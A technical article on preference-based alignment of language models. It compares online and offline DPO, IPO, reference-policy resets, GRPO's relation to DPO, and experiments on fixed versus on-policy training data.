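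Some theorists think exploration bonuses may be less necessary than this suggests. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses online DPO without a bonus, refitted each round to all comparisons so far, and derives a constant bound on its regret. Regret is the total shortfall over all rounds, so a constant bound means it eventually stops growing. The bound can still be very large when β is small. For example, a shortfall of 1/8 per round for 134,000 rounds adds up to almost 17,000.

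### When no policy fits every preference

The sampler changes the optimum when no available policy can match all the preferences at once. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the policy has one parameter and the second response has the highest reward. When every pair was equally common, DPO gave θ = −0.43, while the best value on line 1 was −1.

Suppose instead that the policy samples its own pairs, and each round has unlimited labels on the newest batch. The first round starts from the uniform reference policy, so it also gives −0.43. The second response is now more common, so comparisons involving it count for more, and the second round gives −0.63. The third gives −0.74, and the sequence settles at −0.87, where the policy is the best fit to the pairs it generates. It then scores 2.15 on line 1, up from 2.11 after the first round, which matches the best possible score to two decimal places.

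Online training in this case is a search for a fixed point, because the loss changes whenever the policy does. The fixed point happened to be better than the offline solution, but the search may not settle. Chen, He and colleagues give an example in which preferences are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose each response beats the next in 90 per cent of comparisons and the reference policy is uniform. If the dataset is also uniform, each response wins half its comparisons overall and the policy stays uniform. If the policy samples its own data and slightly favours rock, paper wins more often and becomes more common in the next round, which then makes scissors win more often.

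When IPO uses a fixed reference policy and fully on-policy sampling, the policy provably keeps oscillating if β is below about 0.23 and converges from any starting point if β is above about 0.35. Adding fixed data to each batch also makes the process more stable. The results for DPO are similar but weaker, because its optimum has no explicit formula.

To see whether such cycles occur outside theory, Chen, He and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Simulated training often oscillated on the tables with cycles when β was small. However, they had picked a quality at random for each pair, so one pair might be compared on correctness and another on verbosity. A judge who weighed all the qualities together might produce fewer cycles.

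### An online DPO step as a policy gradient

In the one-parameter example, online sampling took DPO most of the way to the policy that RLHF would have chosen. The gradient shows why. Averaging line 8 over the two possible labels of a pair gives

−β (p − σ(u)) · (∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)).  (21)

If the current policy wrote both responses, either one could equally well have been y₁. Swapping them reverses the sign of p − σ(u), so the two ∇ log π terms contribute the same amount on average. The expected gradient is therefore

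−2β E[(p − σ(u)) · ∇ log π(y₁|x)].  (22)

Training moves against this gradient, so the update has the same form as a policy gradient. The "reward" for a response is its actual chance of beating another sample minus the chance that the implicit reward predicts. Offline DPO doesn't have this form because its responses aren't sampled from the policy being trained.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and σ(u) is one half for every pair. A constant reward has no effect on a policy gradient, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero. Line 22 then reduces to −2β E[p · ∇ log π(y₁|x)]. When the policy is compared with a frozen copy of itself, only y₁ comes from the policy in training, so the gradient of its win rate is E[p · ∇ log π(y₁|x)]. The first step of online DPO therefore follows this gradient, multiplied by 2β.

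Once the policy has left the reference, the σ(u) term begins to act like the KL penalty. When z is small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4. If the differences in both the true and implicit rewards are small, line 22 is therefore approximately

−(β/2) E[(r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) · ∇ log π(y|x)],  (23)

which is −β/2 times the gradient of line 1. Under these conditions, an online DPO step is very nearly a policy-gradient step on the RLHF objective. The approximation fails for large differences, because a win probability can't show how much better a response is once it wins almost every time. The rewards in the one-parameter example differ by up to 2, which is why the process settled at −0.87 instead of −1.

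### The part of the gradient that online DPO leaves out

Line 22 is not the full derivative of the average loss on the policy's own pairs. Changing θ also changes which pairs the policy writes. If ℓ is the loss on a pair, the full derivative is

E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ · (∇ log π(y₁|x) + ∇ log π(y₂|x))].  (24)

Online DPO uses only the first term. The second term would reduce the average loss by making high-loss pairs less common. A pair of equally good responses has an average loss of at least 0.69, because its label can't be predicted better than chance. If people prefer one response 95 per cent of the time, the average loss can be as low as 0.20. The second term would therefore reward a policy for writing pairs that are easy to rank, such as one good summary and one terrible one.

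The effect is visible with two responses whose rewards differ by 2. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy produces the better response 88 per cent of the time. Two independent samples are then usually identical, and an identical pair always has a loss of 0.69. Minimising the full average loss would give a policy that produces the better response only 75 per cent of the time, because that policy would generate more mixed pairs. Leaving out the second term therefore saves computation and also avoids pushing the policy away from π⋆, as the full derivative would.

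Some researchers account for the sampler's dependence on the policy, but they start from a different objective. They treat online training as a bilevel problem: the outer optimisation fits the reward to preferences over the policy's responses, and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward. This captures how the reward and the policy affect each other, but solving it directly takes a lot of computation. *SAIL* (2024) reduces the problem to a single loss, with an added gradient term whose coefficient controls how far training departs from ordinary DPO. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that SAIL performed well in experiments but lacked a proof of convergence.

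### Resetting the reference policy

Developers who train in rounds sometimes replace the reference policy with the latest policy. This changes the objective. If each round finds the exact optimum for the same reward r, line 3 multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again every time, so that after T rounds

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(T · r(x, y)/β),  (25)

where π_0 is the original reference policy. Suppose that two responses are equally probable at first and that one round makes the better one three times as probable as the other. After three rounds it will be 27 times as probable.

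If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, T rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by T. In the example with three responses, ten rounds at β = 1 would give the third response 99.99 per cent of the probability. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous policy, so nothing limits the total distance from the original one.

Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that resetting maximises expected reward in the long run, but object that the policy collapses onto a single response instead of reaching the distribution in line 3. If the reward comes from an imperfect model, resetting also removes the penalty that kept the policy near text the reward model could score reliably.

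Kim and colleagues tested this prediction with REBEL, an earlier method that fits differences in reward and resets the reference each round. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose to 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 per cent by the fifth. A modified version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1 per cent. These results fit the theory, but a drop of less than one point is weak evidence for it. REBEL's β also increased from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² during the first three rounds, so the rounds were not exact repeats.

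A compromise is to use a mixture of the previous and original policies as the reference. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) studied SPIN, which resets its reference policy every round. They used a reference proportional to π_{t−1}^a · π_0^(1−a), where a is between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to penalising KL divergence from both policies, with weight a for the previous policy and 1 − a for the original. In their tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding the penalty for diverging from the original policy helped on some tasks.

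With a fixed reward, the same mixture would keep the exponent in line 25 from growing without limit. The exponent approaches r/(β(1 − a)), so a = 0.5 eventually has the same effect as halving β, and a = 0.9 has the same effect as dividing it by ten. The 3:1 preference would level off at 9:1 with a = 0.5. Chen, He and colleagues prove a related result for IPO. When preferences have a strict and consistent ranking, a full reset drives all the probability onto the top response. A partial reset prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to it.

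### GRPO with two responses

GRPO has an unexpectedly close relationship to online DPO with a reset reference. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, consider GRPO with groups of two, on tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. If both have the same mark, both advantages are zero and the pair has no effect. Leaving aside GRPO's limit on large changes and its division by response length, the update for a mixed pair is

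½ (∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)),  (26)

where y⁺ is the right answer and y⁻ the wrong one. By line 8, a DPO update has the same direction, and when the policy equals the reference policy it is exactly β times as large. Two-response GRPO without a KL penalty is therefore online DPO with a program as the judge, no tied pairs, and a reference policy that resets at every step.

Wu and colleagues show that pairs of answers are enough for GRPO to estimate how good an average answer is, on average over many updates. Many practitioners had assumed that this required large groups. If the model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, a correct answer's partner is wrong 80 per cent of the time, so the correct answer's average advantage is 0.8. A wrong answer's average advantage is −0.2. A very large group would give 2 and −0.5, both 2.5 times as large. This multiplier is 2 when the model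 gets a question right half the time and 10 when it gets it right 1 per cent of the time, so large groups give relatively more weight than pairs to very hard and very easy questions.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, groups of two responses retained 98.1 per cent of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time. They attribute this to the contrast between right and wrong answers. Both come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared noise.

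The relationship extends to larger groups. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of differences like the one in line 26, taken over every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the group. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and no limit on large changes.

The algorithms share these building blocks but are not equivalent. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with graded rewards, in which one response has a reward of 1.0 and another 0.6. If they are the only two in the group, their GRPO advantages differ by 2. If the group also contains responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference shrinks to about 0.9. In DPO, the weight on a pair never depends on any other responses.

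The weights also determine where training stops. DPO's weights balance once the policy correctly predicts the judge's preferences, as line 21 shows. In GRPO without a KL penalty, the update disappears only when all the answers in a group have the same mark. Wu and colleagues' subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", therefore fits online DPO much better than the original DPO. They describe two-response GRPO as an online reinforcement learning variant of DPO.

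### Who labels the new pairs

How much the policy can learn from its own responses depends heavily on where the labels come from. When people label each new batch, every round adds information about what they prefer, including among responses that no earlier dataset contained. If the policy has started to invent claims of massive earthquake damage, the raters will see those claims and can reject them. Both the coverage theorem and XPO's guarantee assume this kind of labelling, which reflects the true preferences. A program that runs the model's code and reports whether it works also adds information from outside the model.

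A reward model fitted before training adds no information about people's preferences, by the earlier data-processing argument. It can still help because it can score the current policy's responses, and DPO's implicit reward may extrapolate worse to them. It can also provide the difference between two scores instead of a single noisy choice. Kim and colleagues prove that when a policy learns from such differences, the error from having only n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for preference labels. But the reward model's error remains, however many rounds the developer runs. The same is true of any fixed judge with mistaken preferences, because the policy converges to the judge's preferences rather than those of the people the judge stands in for.

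In self-labelling, the policy's implicit reward supplies the labels. If the policy draws each label at random with the probability it predicts, then p = σ(u) for every pair, and the expected gradient in line 21 is zero. If it wrongly ranks summary C above summary A by 0.5, it will label C as better 62 per cent of the time, which is the probability it already predicted. Any batch will contain slightly more or fewer such labels by chance, so the policy will still move a little. The next round's labels will follow the changed policy, and nothing will correct the shift.

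A developer could instead always label the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner. Then p is 1 for every pair the policy already ranks that way, and training widens the existing gaps. C's lead over A grows just as it would if the ranking were right. This method can't pick a winner at the start of training, because every implicit reward is zero.

Self-labelled pairs are more useful when they supplement human labels. *SAIL* mixes the original preference data with new pairs made in one of three ways: the policy relabels responses from the dataset, the policy labels its own responses, or a reward model trained offline labels the policy's responses. All three designs keep the human labels, which can correct some of the policy's mistakes.

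Prompting a language model to judge which of two responses is better is not self-labelling in this strict sense, even if the same model wrote both, because its judgement need not match its implicit reward. For example, a model may identify an invented claim that it was likely to write. Training on these judgements can make the policy more consistent with what the model has already learned, but it can't teach preferences the model has never learned. Each new round will also reinforce any systematic bias in the model's judgements, such as favouring long answers.

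## Experiments comparing fixed data with the policy's own outputs

A controlled test of on-policy data would change only where the responses come from. Comparing DPO with PPO doesn't do this, because the two methods also differ in their loss, their learning rate and how much tuning they need. Several teams have held more of these factors constant, and in most of their experiments a policy improved more by training on its own responses than on a fixed dataset. But the teams disagree about why, and a 2026 study found no consistent advantage to on-policy data.

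### Comparisons from 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared offline DPO with PPO, so the comparison changed both the algorithm and the data. According to Swamy and colleagues, it favoured two explanations for PPO's advantage: fixed data cover too few responses, and the offline loss has extra local minima where training can get stuck.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by a team at Google DeepMind, used IPO's squared error for both online and offline training of policies with 770 million parameters. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs in four public datasets and judged the finished policies. Offline runs trained on those pairs. Online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new samples from the policy. Online training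 generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and its best policies were better on all four datasets. The team tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning probably doesn't explain the online advantage.

The DeepMind team then saved every pair from an online run and trained on them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, since the starting policy and every update are the same. In random order, the same pairs were hardly better than the original fixed data on three of the four datasets, though a little shuffling did no harm. The team concluded that coverage alone can't explain the gap between online and fixed-data training, and that the pairs need to come from a policy close to the current one.

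Training on better responses didn't help much either. A new policy trained offline on pairs from the finished online policy improved only slightly on the supervised model. Pairs that resembled the starting policy's own responses worked better.

The shuffling result may be partly specific to IPO. IPO's optimum can depend on where the responses come from, even under conditions where DPO's does not. Shuffling mixes responses from early and late policies, so it can change which policy the loss favours at each stage. The same test with DPO might give a different result.

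In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separately examined on-policy sampling and the "negative gradient", in which the loss actively lowers the probability of some responses, as it does in both DPO and PPO. The team, which included four of DPO's inventors, used small bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets. Each feature helped, and their benefits were complementary. They mattered most when the reference policy seldom produced the best responses. If it already produced them often, supervised training on good responses could be enough.

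Tajwar and colleagues argue that both features let training move probability quickly onto a few high-reward responses, whereas the maximum likelihood objective favours raising the probability of all the good ones. They classify RLHF with a fixed reward model as "offline model-based RL", in which a learner trains against a model built from previously collected data. They place DPO closer to offline model-free methods because it has no separate reward model.

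### One loss, two sources of data

In 2025 Swamy and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison, using DPO for both the offline and online policies. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the human-written summaries in the Reddit data. They then trained the offline version for one pass through about 93,000 human-labelled pairs.

For the online version, the team first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with one added layer to output a score. The fine-tuned policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model ranked them. The highest-ranked summary became the preferred response and the lowest-ranked the rejected one. The team then ran DPO on these new pairs with the same β, learning rate and number of steps. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the team repeated the training with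 three random seeds.

Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the human labels. Poor tuning of offline DPO is unlikely to explain the gap, because its scores were well above those in earlier papers.

The data were "online" only in the sense that the policy generated all the responses itself, in one batch before training, so they became slightly off-policy after the first update. The advantage therefore doesn't require continual resampling, which fits the DeepMind finding that a little shuffling is harmless.

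In another experiment, the team started from a policy already trained with offline DPO. The policy generated new summaries, the same reward model ranked them, and a round of DPO on these pairs raised the win rate again. A second pass through the human pairs improved the policy less. The reward model had therefore learned something useful from the human labels that offline DPO had not.

This gain doesn't seem to be due to using GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues also measured an objective that needs no judge, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with a KL penalty. The extra online round improved that too.

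Still, the online and offline runs differ in more than the source of their responses. Each online pair contains the best and worst of 25 summaries. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the best and worst scores differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random samples, so the online pairs show a much clearer contrast. The online labels also come from a reward model instead of people. The online round after offline DPO used the offline DPO policy as its reference, which allows more total movement away from the supervised model, while the second pass through the human pairs kept the original reference.

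### Explanations that the tests weaken

Both versions took the same number of gradient steps with the same optimiser, so neither extra training nor the PPO algorithm can explain the gap in this experiment. They also had the same form of regularisation. Song and colleagues' HyPO results likewise suggest that regularisation doesn't fully explain the gap between DPO and PPO, since an explicit KL penalty closed only part of it.

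A subtler possibility is that redundant samples make a good policy easier to find, as in the Sudoku example. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, nearly tripling the number of online pairs. The win rate hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't refute it, since the benefit of such samples may already have reached its limit with the first 93,000 pairs.

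They also considered whether reward models simply make better use of varied data, since the summaries in the human-labelled pairs came from many different policies. They repeated the experiment using pairs sampled only from the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round after offline DPO still improved the policy, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

In the same test, online DPO starting from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO. Sampling from the policy during training brought no advantage once the fixed pairs came from the model it started from. Much of the original gap may therefore have existed because the summaries in the human-labelled pairs came from other models. However, the comparison is confounded because GPT-4o both labelled the offline pairs and judged the final summaries, while the online labels came from a reward model trained to imitate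 GPT-4o.

### Are verifiers easier to learn than generators?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on how hard it is to learn a reward compared with a policy. They trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint and data. One scored the whole summary directly, one used the summary's log-probability, and one used DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference policy. On new human-labelled pairs, the model that scored summaries directly did best and the one that used DPO's implicit reward did worst.

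They then used each model to choose the best of N summaries from a policy. As N grew, the three models ranked in the same order as before. The separate reward model was better both at classifying pairs like those in its training data and at judging new summaries.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) report a similar difference. They trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters to predict people's choices in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF. Models that output a score were right about 65 per cent of the time on average, while models trained with DPO were right 54 per cent. However, according to the paper's main description, the DPO test compared the raw probabilities of the two responses without the reference policy, so it may understate how well DPO's implicit reward predicts preferences.

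A maze gives some intuition for why a score should be easier to learn than a policy. Suppose the maze has 100 squares with four possible moves from each, and the learner knows where the walls are but not which square is the goal. There are only 100 possible goals, so the learner could identify the right one with as few as seven yes-or-no answers. A policy has to specify a move from every square, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and picking out one could take 200 answers. But at most a tiny fraction of these policies give the best route to any goal, and a learner that first finds the goal and then plans a route never has to consider the rest.

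Swamy and colleagues describe the reward model as a verifier and the policy as a generator. Fitting a reward model first, then optimising a policy against it, restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This two-stage method can therefore need fewer labels than offline DPO, which searches all the policies the network can represent.

DPO would provably return the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the policies that are best for simple rewards, provided the network can represent the solutions involved. Nobody knows a convenient way to impose that restriction directly, but training a reward model and then optimising against it has the same effect.

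The maze exaggerates one part of the argument, because the reward model and the policy in the experiments had almost the same architecture. The reward model could therefore in principle represent rewards as complicated as any policy. So the hypothesis also assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. A DPO policy can't benefit as much from this tendency because, as the token-level derivation showed, its next-token probabilities must reflect the value of everything that might follow, whereas a reward model only has to score text that already exists.

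Shi and colleagues' two-token example proves that a gap of this kind can exist, but not that it explains the results on summaries. Swamy and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence on whether it does.

- Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.
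- When the task was to write two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. With so little text to plan, writing should be about as easy as judging.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a particular human summary, the online round brought no improvement. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

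These results fit the hypothesis, but each has other possible causes. Small and large reward models might perform alike because noisy labels limit both. The policy sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so many of its 25 two-word summaries were probably identical or nearly so, leaving little to learn from. And a reward model that can't predict overlap with a summary it isn't given will produce poor labels under almost any theory of online training.

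Nobody has directly measured how complex the reward and the best policy are for summarisation. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear with enough human labels, but it stayed at 10 to 12 points at every dataset size tested. Swamy and colleagues reply that the full dataset is probably still far too small, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested. They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

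### A case where offline DPO held its own

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared offline and online training on HH-RLHF with Qwen2.5-7B. As the offline DPO model moved further from the reference policy, it kept getting better at predicting people's choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the supervised model rose at first and then fell.

The policy's outputs got worse while it was still improving at classifying held-out pairs. This is strong evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause, because an overfitted classifier gets worse on new examples from the same source. The held-out pairs don't measure the quality of what the policy writes. The offline bandit view predicts this kind of failure.

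In the same study, GRPO trained against a learned reward model showed no such decline over the range tested. But at low KL divergences from the reference policy, offline DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence, which is the opposite of the DeepMind result.

The table gives the final scores. GPT-5.2 compared each policy with the supervised model on HH-RLHF, and Skywork, a separate reward model, scored the responses. The last column shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on another dataset, UltraFeedback. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, compares several samples instead of learning a value function.

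| | HH-RLHF win rate | Skywork score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 | 6.6 | 68.7 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 7.5 | 69.3 |
| Offline IPO | 84.5 | 8.5 | 72.4 |
| Online IPO | 83.4 | 8.9 | 74.6 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 7.8 | 72.8 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 8.2 | 73.3 |
| RLOO | 84.6 | 8.6 | 70.6 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 | 10.4 | 77.9 |

Whether online DPO beats offline DPO here depends on the judge. Offline DPO scores 2.7 points higher on HH-RLHF when GPT-5.2 is the judge, but online DPO scores higher when Skywork is. Neither difference is reliable, because online DPO's results varied a good deal across the three seeds. PPO is worse than offline DPO in the first column and better in the other two.

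The choice between online DPO and a policy-gradient method seems to matter less than whether the training data are fixed or come from the policy itself. When He and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the two methods gave nearly the same results at each distance from the reference policy. This result agrees with the gradient analysis of online DPO. It also suggests that earlier comparisons of PPO with offline DPO mostly measured the effects of fresh samples and a reward model, not of PPO itself.

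Online training might have helped less here than in the Reddit experiments because the policy was a newer and stronger model, or because online DPO used two random samples per prompt instead of the best and worst of 25. Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that fresh samples would also have less to add if the supervised model already wrote good replies fairly often. None of the experiments isolates these factors.

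### What Ultra-DPO adds

He and colleagues designed Ultra-DPO to combine real human labels with training on the policy's own responses. It keeps the DPO loss on human-labelled pairs and adds a small policy-gradient term on new samples, with the policy's own implicit reward as the score. Training moves the parameters in the direction

−∇L(θ) + λ(β₁ − β₂) · E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · ∇ log π(y|x)],  (27)

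where L is the DPO loss with β = β₁, β₂ is the weight of a KL penalty on the new samples, and λ sets the size of the added term.

The average in line 27 equals the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The best results came with β₁ larger than β₂, so the new term rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. Like other forms of self-labelling, the new term only extends changes that DPO has already made, which helps as long as those changes are mostly right. HyPO instead penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, and both methods improved on DPO in their own tests.

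The results are sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.03, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 87.8 per cent, against 83.1 per cent without the added term. With λ = 0.05, it reached 86.9 per cent and then fell to 54.9 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 it ended at 2.2 per cent. When ranking pairs of the policy's own new responses, the policy's implicit reward agreed with GPT-5.2 only 60 per cent of the time early in training and 55 per cent at the end.

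He and colleagues also found that at high KL divergences, the online baselines' implicit rewards agreed with human labels less than half the time. They take this as a sign that the policies were exploiting errors in the reward model. They may be right, but the DeepMind team found similarly low accuracy in online policies that wrote better responses than the offline ones, so low accuracy is weak evidence that a policy has gone wrong.

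### How much depends on the judge

In an experiment by Afzali and colleagues with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, a poor judge removed nearly all the benefit of online training. One online run took its labels from a dedicated reward model, and two others took them from weak models trained on a limited set of human labels. All the judges had about 500 million parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. Each score is how often a separate reward model rated the trained policy's response above the supervised model's.

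| Judge for online DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Weak model | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Weak model, with pairs weighted by its confidence | 55.1 | 46.2 |

On Reddit summaries, training with either weak judge left the policy worse than the supervised model. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the old responses the weak judges learned from and the new ones they had to judge. That probably contributed, but the dedicated reward model also had to judge responses it hadn't seen. Its training data also differed from theirs, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

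The weak models did much better as judges of a fixed dataset. With confidence-weighted labels on existing responses, a policy of the same size scored 73.3 on HH-RLHF and 62.7 on Reddit summaries. A later table gives 61.3 and 56.6, but these match the results for a different model, OPT-13B, and are probably a copying error. Both sets of figures are well above the online scores with a weak judge. So if the judge can't rank the policy's new responses, old responses that it can rank are more useful.

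The offline experiments are also relevant to the confounders in Swamy and colleagues' comparison. Afzali and colleagues kept the responses fixed and replaced human labels with a weak model's labels. This raised the average score by one point or less for policies with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. When they kept only the 30 per cent of pairs about which the weak model was most confident, the scores were 4.4 and 6.4 points higher than with human labels.

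Those pairs have a large difference in score, much like the best and worst of 25 samples. Part of online DPO's advantage in the Reddit experiments could come from choosing clear contrasts, which a developer can also do with fixed responses. The evidence is limited because these were single runs and each policy competed against its own supervised starting point. A more direct test would have the same reward model choose equally clear pairs from old and new responses.

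### Explanations that remain

Two compatible explanations fit most of these results. A separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, as Swamy and colleagues propose. Training on responses close to the current policy may also help in itself, especially when the network can't fit every preference at once. The DeepMind team found that larger policies did not close the gap, which is some evidence against limited capacity as the main cause.

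Swamy and colleagues argue from their data-processing argument that the second explanation lacks a mechanism. But that argument concerns a learner with unlimited computing power, and their own test with pairs from the supervised model suggests that the choice of pairs matters in practice.

Poor coverage is still a plausible reason for the decline in offline DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF. The shuffling test shows only that having a wide range of responses somewhere in the dataset isn't enough to match online training.

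### What developers use

In 2025 Swamy and colleagues observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, were also trained on-policy. Developers still used DPO, for example in Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

One reason to use offline DPO is that it needs less compute. In He and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO took 19 GPU-hours, GRPO took 31 and PPO took 58, including the time to train a reward model. The gain from an online round after offline DPO suggests that developers can also start with offline DPO and then train online. The online round needs good preference labels, though. When He and colleagues followed DPO with a round labelled by the policy's own implicit reward, the win rate fell from 84.9 to 82.9 per cent.
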